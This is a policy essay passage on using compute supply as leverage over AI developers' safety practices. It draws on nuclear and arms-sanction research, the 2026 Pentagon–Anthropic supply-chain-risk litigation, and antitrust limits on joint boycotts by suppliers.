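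In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Nicholas Miller (2014) combined statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000 with a new record of American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that sanctions did little to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way. But after new laws in the late 1970s made American threats of sanctions credible, countries that depended on the United States were less likely to start a programme. The countries that still started programmes were mostly those with little to lose from sanctions, so the sanctions that the United States actually imposed usually failed.

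If compute works the same way, a supplier will have most influence before a developer commits to a dangerous project. Judging the policy only by the developers that suppliers cut off would also underrate it, because that would leave out the developers that complied. This makes success hard to prove, since a developer that never released a reckless model may have been careful anyway, just as a country that never built a bomb may never have wanted one.

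Nuclear supply may also have encouraged weapons programmes. In *Spreading Temptation*, Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received civilian help were more likely to begin weapons programmes, especially if they faced a military threat. This may be partly because governments already considering a bomb had an extra reason to seek reactors. Miller disputed the general conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), arguing that a civilian programme makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. These effects would raise both p and V in the formula above.

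The comparison with AI has limits. Inspectors can weigh uranium and look for traces of forbidden work, but they can't tell by counting chips whether a developer tested its model properly. Nuclear conditions prohibit fairly definite acts, while a condition on internal governance requires competence and good judgement. States that gave up nuclear weapons also often received military protection in return, which no cloud company can offer.

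### Do arms suppliers gain influence?

The evidence from arms supplies is less encouraging. In *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* (2011), Patricia Sullivan, Brock Tessman and Xiaojun Li tested whether more American military aid made recipients more cooperative towards the United States between 1990 and 2004. They allowed for the possibility that cooperation also affected how much aid a country received. With few exceptions, countries that got more aid cooperated less.

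The study's explanation is "reverse leverage". The United States gives the most aid to governments it badly needs, and those governments know it can't easily abandon them. But the study measures broad cooperation, and a generally uncooperative recipient could still keep a specific promise about how it uses its weapons. The study also covers aid, while most AI developers pay for their compute.

Turkey used reverse leverage openly. In 1975 the US Congress stopped arms supplies to Turkey, which had used American weapons in its invasion of Cyprus the year before. Turkey responded by suspending American operations at bases on its territory. Congress lifted the embargo in 1978, and Turkish troops are still in Cyprus.

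A developer can gain leverage over a supplier that depends on its money, much as a country can through military bases. Anthropic provides over a third of SpaceX's revenue, and a supplier that dependent on one customer may have less power to impose conditions. The UAE seems to have had similar leverage over the United States, which let it have chips without licences largely because it wanted the UAE's military help and investment.

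The nuclear and arms studies are more consistent than they seem. The countries that held back in Miller's study depended on the United States, whereas the largest recipients in the study by Sullivan and colleagues were often countries that the United States depended on. Supply therefore seems to give the supplier influence only if the recipient depends on the supplier more than the supplier depends on it, and large deliveries can reverse that balance.

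### How conditions fail

A supplier can use its leverage to seek money or changes in ownership, as the United States did when it took a share of revenue from chip sales to China and told G42 to become an American company. Such conditions may serve other legitimate aims, but they don't require anyone to test a model. A revenue share also makes a threat to refuse licences less believable, because the government would also lose money.

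A condition may lead a developer to fake compliance instead of changing its behaviour. Suppose real outside testing costs $200 million, a convincing imitation costs $20 million, and the developer would lose $1.5 billion if the supplier exposed and punished the fraud. Faking the tests then pays unless the chance of being caught and punished is above 12 per cent. If the supplier checks only whether a report exists, the imitation may pass every time. A larger threat makes this problem worse in one respect, because a developer that can't meet the condition in time has more reason to fake it.

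If a rival supplier offers the same chips without the condition, the developer loses almost nothing when the first supplier withholds them, however valuable the chips are. A rival with limited capacity weakens the threat less. If it can replace only a third of what the developer needs, the developer still loses about two-thirds of the value. The supplier also has no leverage if its chips are worth nothing to the developer, as when Beijing kept its companies from buying the H200s that Washington was willing to sell.

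*Punishing the innocent.* A developer will also ask whether complying would protect it. If q is the chance of losing the supply even when it complies, the condition becomes:

cost of complying < (p − q) × (V − A)

A biased or unpredictable supplier has less influence over developers, even if its threats are frightening. Suppose a developer has a 50 per cent chance of losing its supply if it breaks the rules and a 40 per cent chance if it keeps them. Complying then reduces the risk by only 10 percentage points. In the earlier example, that reduction is worth $150 million, less than the $200 million that the testing costs. If the risk for a compliant developer fell to 10 per cent, complying would be worth $600 million.

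A competitor such as SpaceX is especially likely to have a high q, or at least to appear to have one. In February 2026, Musk called Anthropic evil and told the company to "Fix it", IBTimes UK reports. If Musk could cut Anthropic off over a complaint like that, having outside testers would do little to protect it. Similarly, Anthropic warned investors that cloud companies might favour their own models when allocating computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

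### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the US government used a much larger threat against Anthropic to get fewer restrictions on an AI model. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon replied that a private vendor should not decide how the armed forces use what they have bought.

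On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the designation required all military contractors, suppliers and partners to cut commercial ties with Anthropic.

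The contract gave the Pentagon little leverage because it was worth at most $200 million, and by the third quarter Anthropic took in about that much every day. The threat to Anthropic's business partners was far more serious. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply much of Anthropic's computing power and also work for the Pentagon. If read literally, the order would have made them choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, so the government could have put Anthropic's computing power at risk without owning any of it.

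That did not happen. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in northern California issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In May SpaceX, a large military contractor, began leasing chips to Anthropic, so it evidently did not think the dispute prevented them from doing business.

Judge Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, and Anthropic won on four of its five claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no notice or chance to respond. In an internal memo, the Pentagon had raised Anthropic's risk level because of how the company dealt with the press. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that, days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide its technology. Lin thought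 it made no sense to treat the same company as both essential to national security and a threat to it. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

But the government had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. A different court, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), heard that case and ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law does not require a bad motive.

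The two courts also disagreed about the technology. Lin found that Anthropic had no back door into models it had delivered for national security systems. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

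The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. According to these reports, the surviving designation restricts who may use Anthropic's products but not who may supply the company with chips. Contractors that rely on Claude still face legal risk and disruption.

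On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse expects the full court to grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 that court has reversed panels that sided with the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

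Anthropic kept its restrictions, possibly because it expected the courts to limit the punishment, which would make p small. It may also have thought complying would do it serious harm, since it presents itself to customers and employees as a careful company. Its revenue kept growing despite the pressure, from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third.

The Pentagon's concern was reasonable, because an army can't plan operations that depend on a tool that may refuse an order. But if its pressure had worked, Anthropic would have given up two of its limits on how people use its model. A government that can tell suppliers to drop a careless developer can use the same power against a careful one. The ruling may also discourage other suppliers from setting conditions. A cloud company might hesitate to put safety terms into a contract with the Pentagon if a court can treat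 a seller's openly stated restrictions as a security risk.

### Guarding against abuse

Published criteria would make it harder for a supplier to punish a developer over politics or commercial rivalry. They should describe conduct that an outsider can recognise, such as releasing a model without the safeguards the developer's own framework requires. They should also list what doesn't count, including public criticism of the supplier or the government. Musk's phrase about harming humanity doesn't meet these requirements, and neither does a risk rating that goes up when a company talks to journalists.

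An independent assessor should establish the facts before anyone imposes a serious penalty. The Pentagon's case depended partly on whether Anthropic could change a model after delivery. An expert with access could have examined that technical question at the start. Lin wrote that the government's risk assessment was based on a misunderstanding that Anthropic could easily have corrected. Some of the access an assessor would need already exists. Anthropic has let six METR employees use its internal tools and systems, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*, though METR's reports may have to leave out some confidential information.

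The developer also needs notice and a quick appeal. Anthropic got its preliminary injunction in 27 days but waited six months for a final judgment. If it had been cut off from its SpaceX chips at the start of those six months, then on the earlier assumptions it would have lost $3 billion before the court vindicated it. But a reckless developer could use a slow appeal to keep a dangerous model running. A sensible compromise would let the supplier immediately suspend that model alone and require an independent panel to decide the appeal within perhaps two weeks.

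The contract could also make a supplier pay for a suspension that the panel finds unjustified. This would lower q, but the payment has to be moderate, because a supplier might never suspend anyone if a mistake could cost it billions.

### Can suppliers agree on common terms?

If suppliers agreed on common terms, a developer couldn't shop around for the least demanding one. After India's 1974 test, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their conditions. In 1992 its members agreed to require inspections at all of a buyer's nuclear sites, the condition that India had avoided at Tarapur. But in 2008 they exempted India under American pressure, which shows that one member's strong desire for a particular customer can weaken an agreement among suppliers.

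Those suppliers were governments. Private companies that agree on whom to refuse can break antitrust law, which in the United States forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers and textile makers had jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal even if the copying was wrong. Courts have since become more willing to consider the reasons for a joint refusal, but cloud companies that agreed to cut off a competing AI developer would still take a large legal risk.

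A fair procedure can affect whether a boycott is lawful. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange told its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to a securities dealer and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court found that this violated antitrust law, largely because he had received no notice or hearing. But the exchange had a legal duty to regulate its members. Cloud companies have no such duty, so a hearing alone would not make their boycott lawful.

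The safer course is for an independent body to publish a safety standard and for each supplier to decide separately whether to require it. Suppliers could help with the technical details but should not vote on whether a rival has passed, discuss prices, or promise each other to refuse anyone. They could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge the arrangement.

Suppliers acting separately might still undercut one another, especially once chips are plentiful. Congress could prevent this by making the terms compulsory or by protecting a limited agreement from antitrust claims. The Defense Production Act already gives companies that join certain government-sponsored agreements a defence against antitrust lawsuits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Officials supervised those agreements,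 which reduces the danger of a private cartel. But after the Pentagon dispute, a developer would have good reason to want a right of appeal against the officials too.
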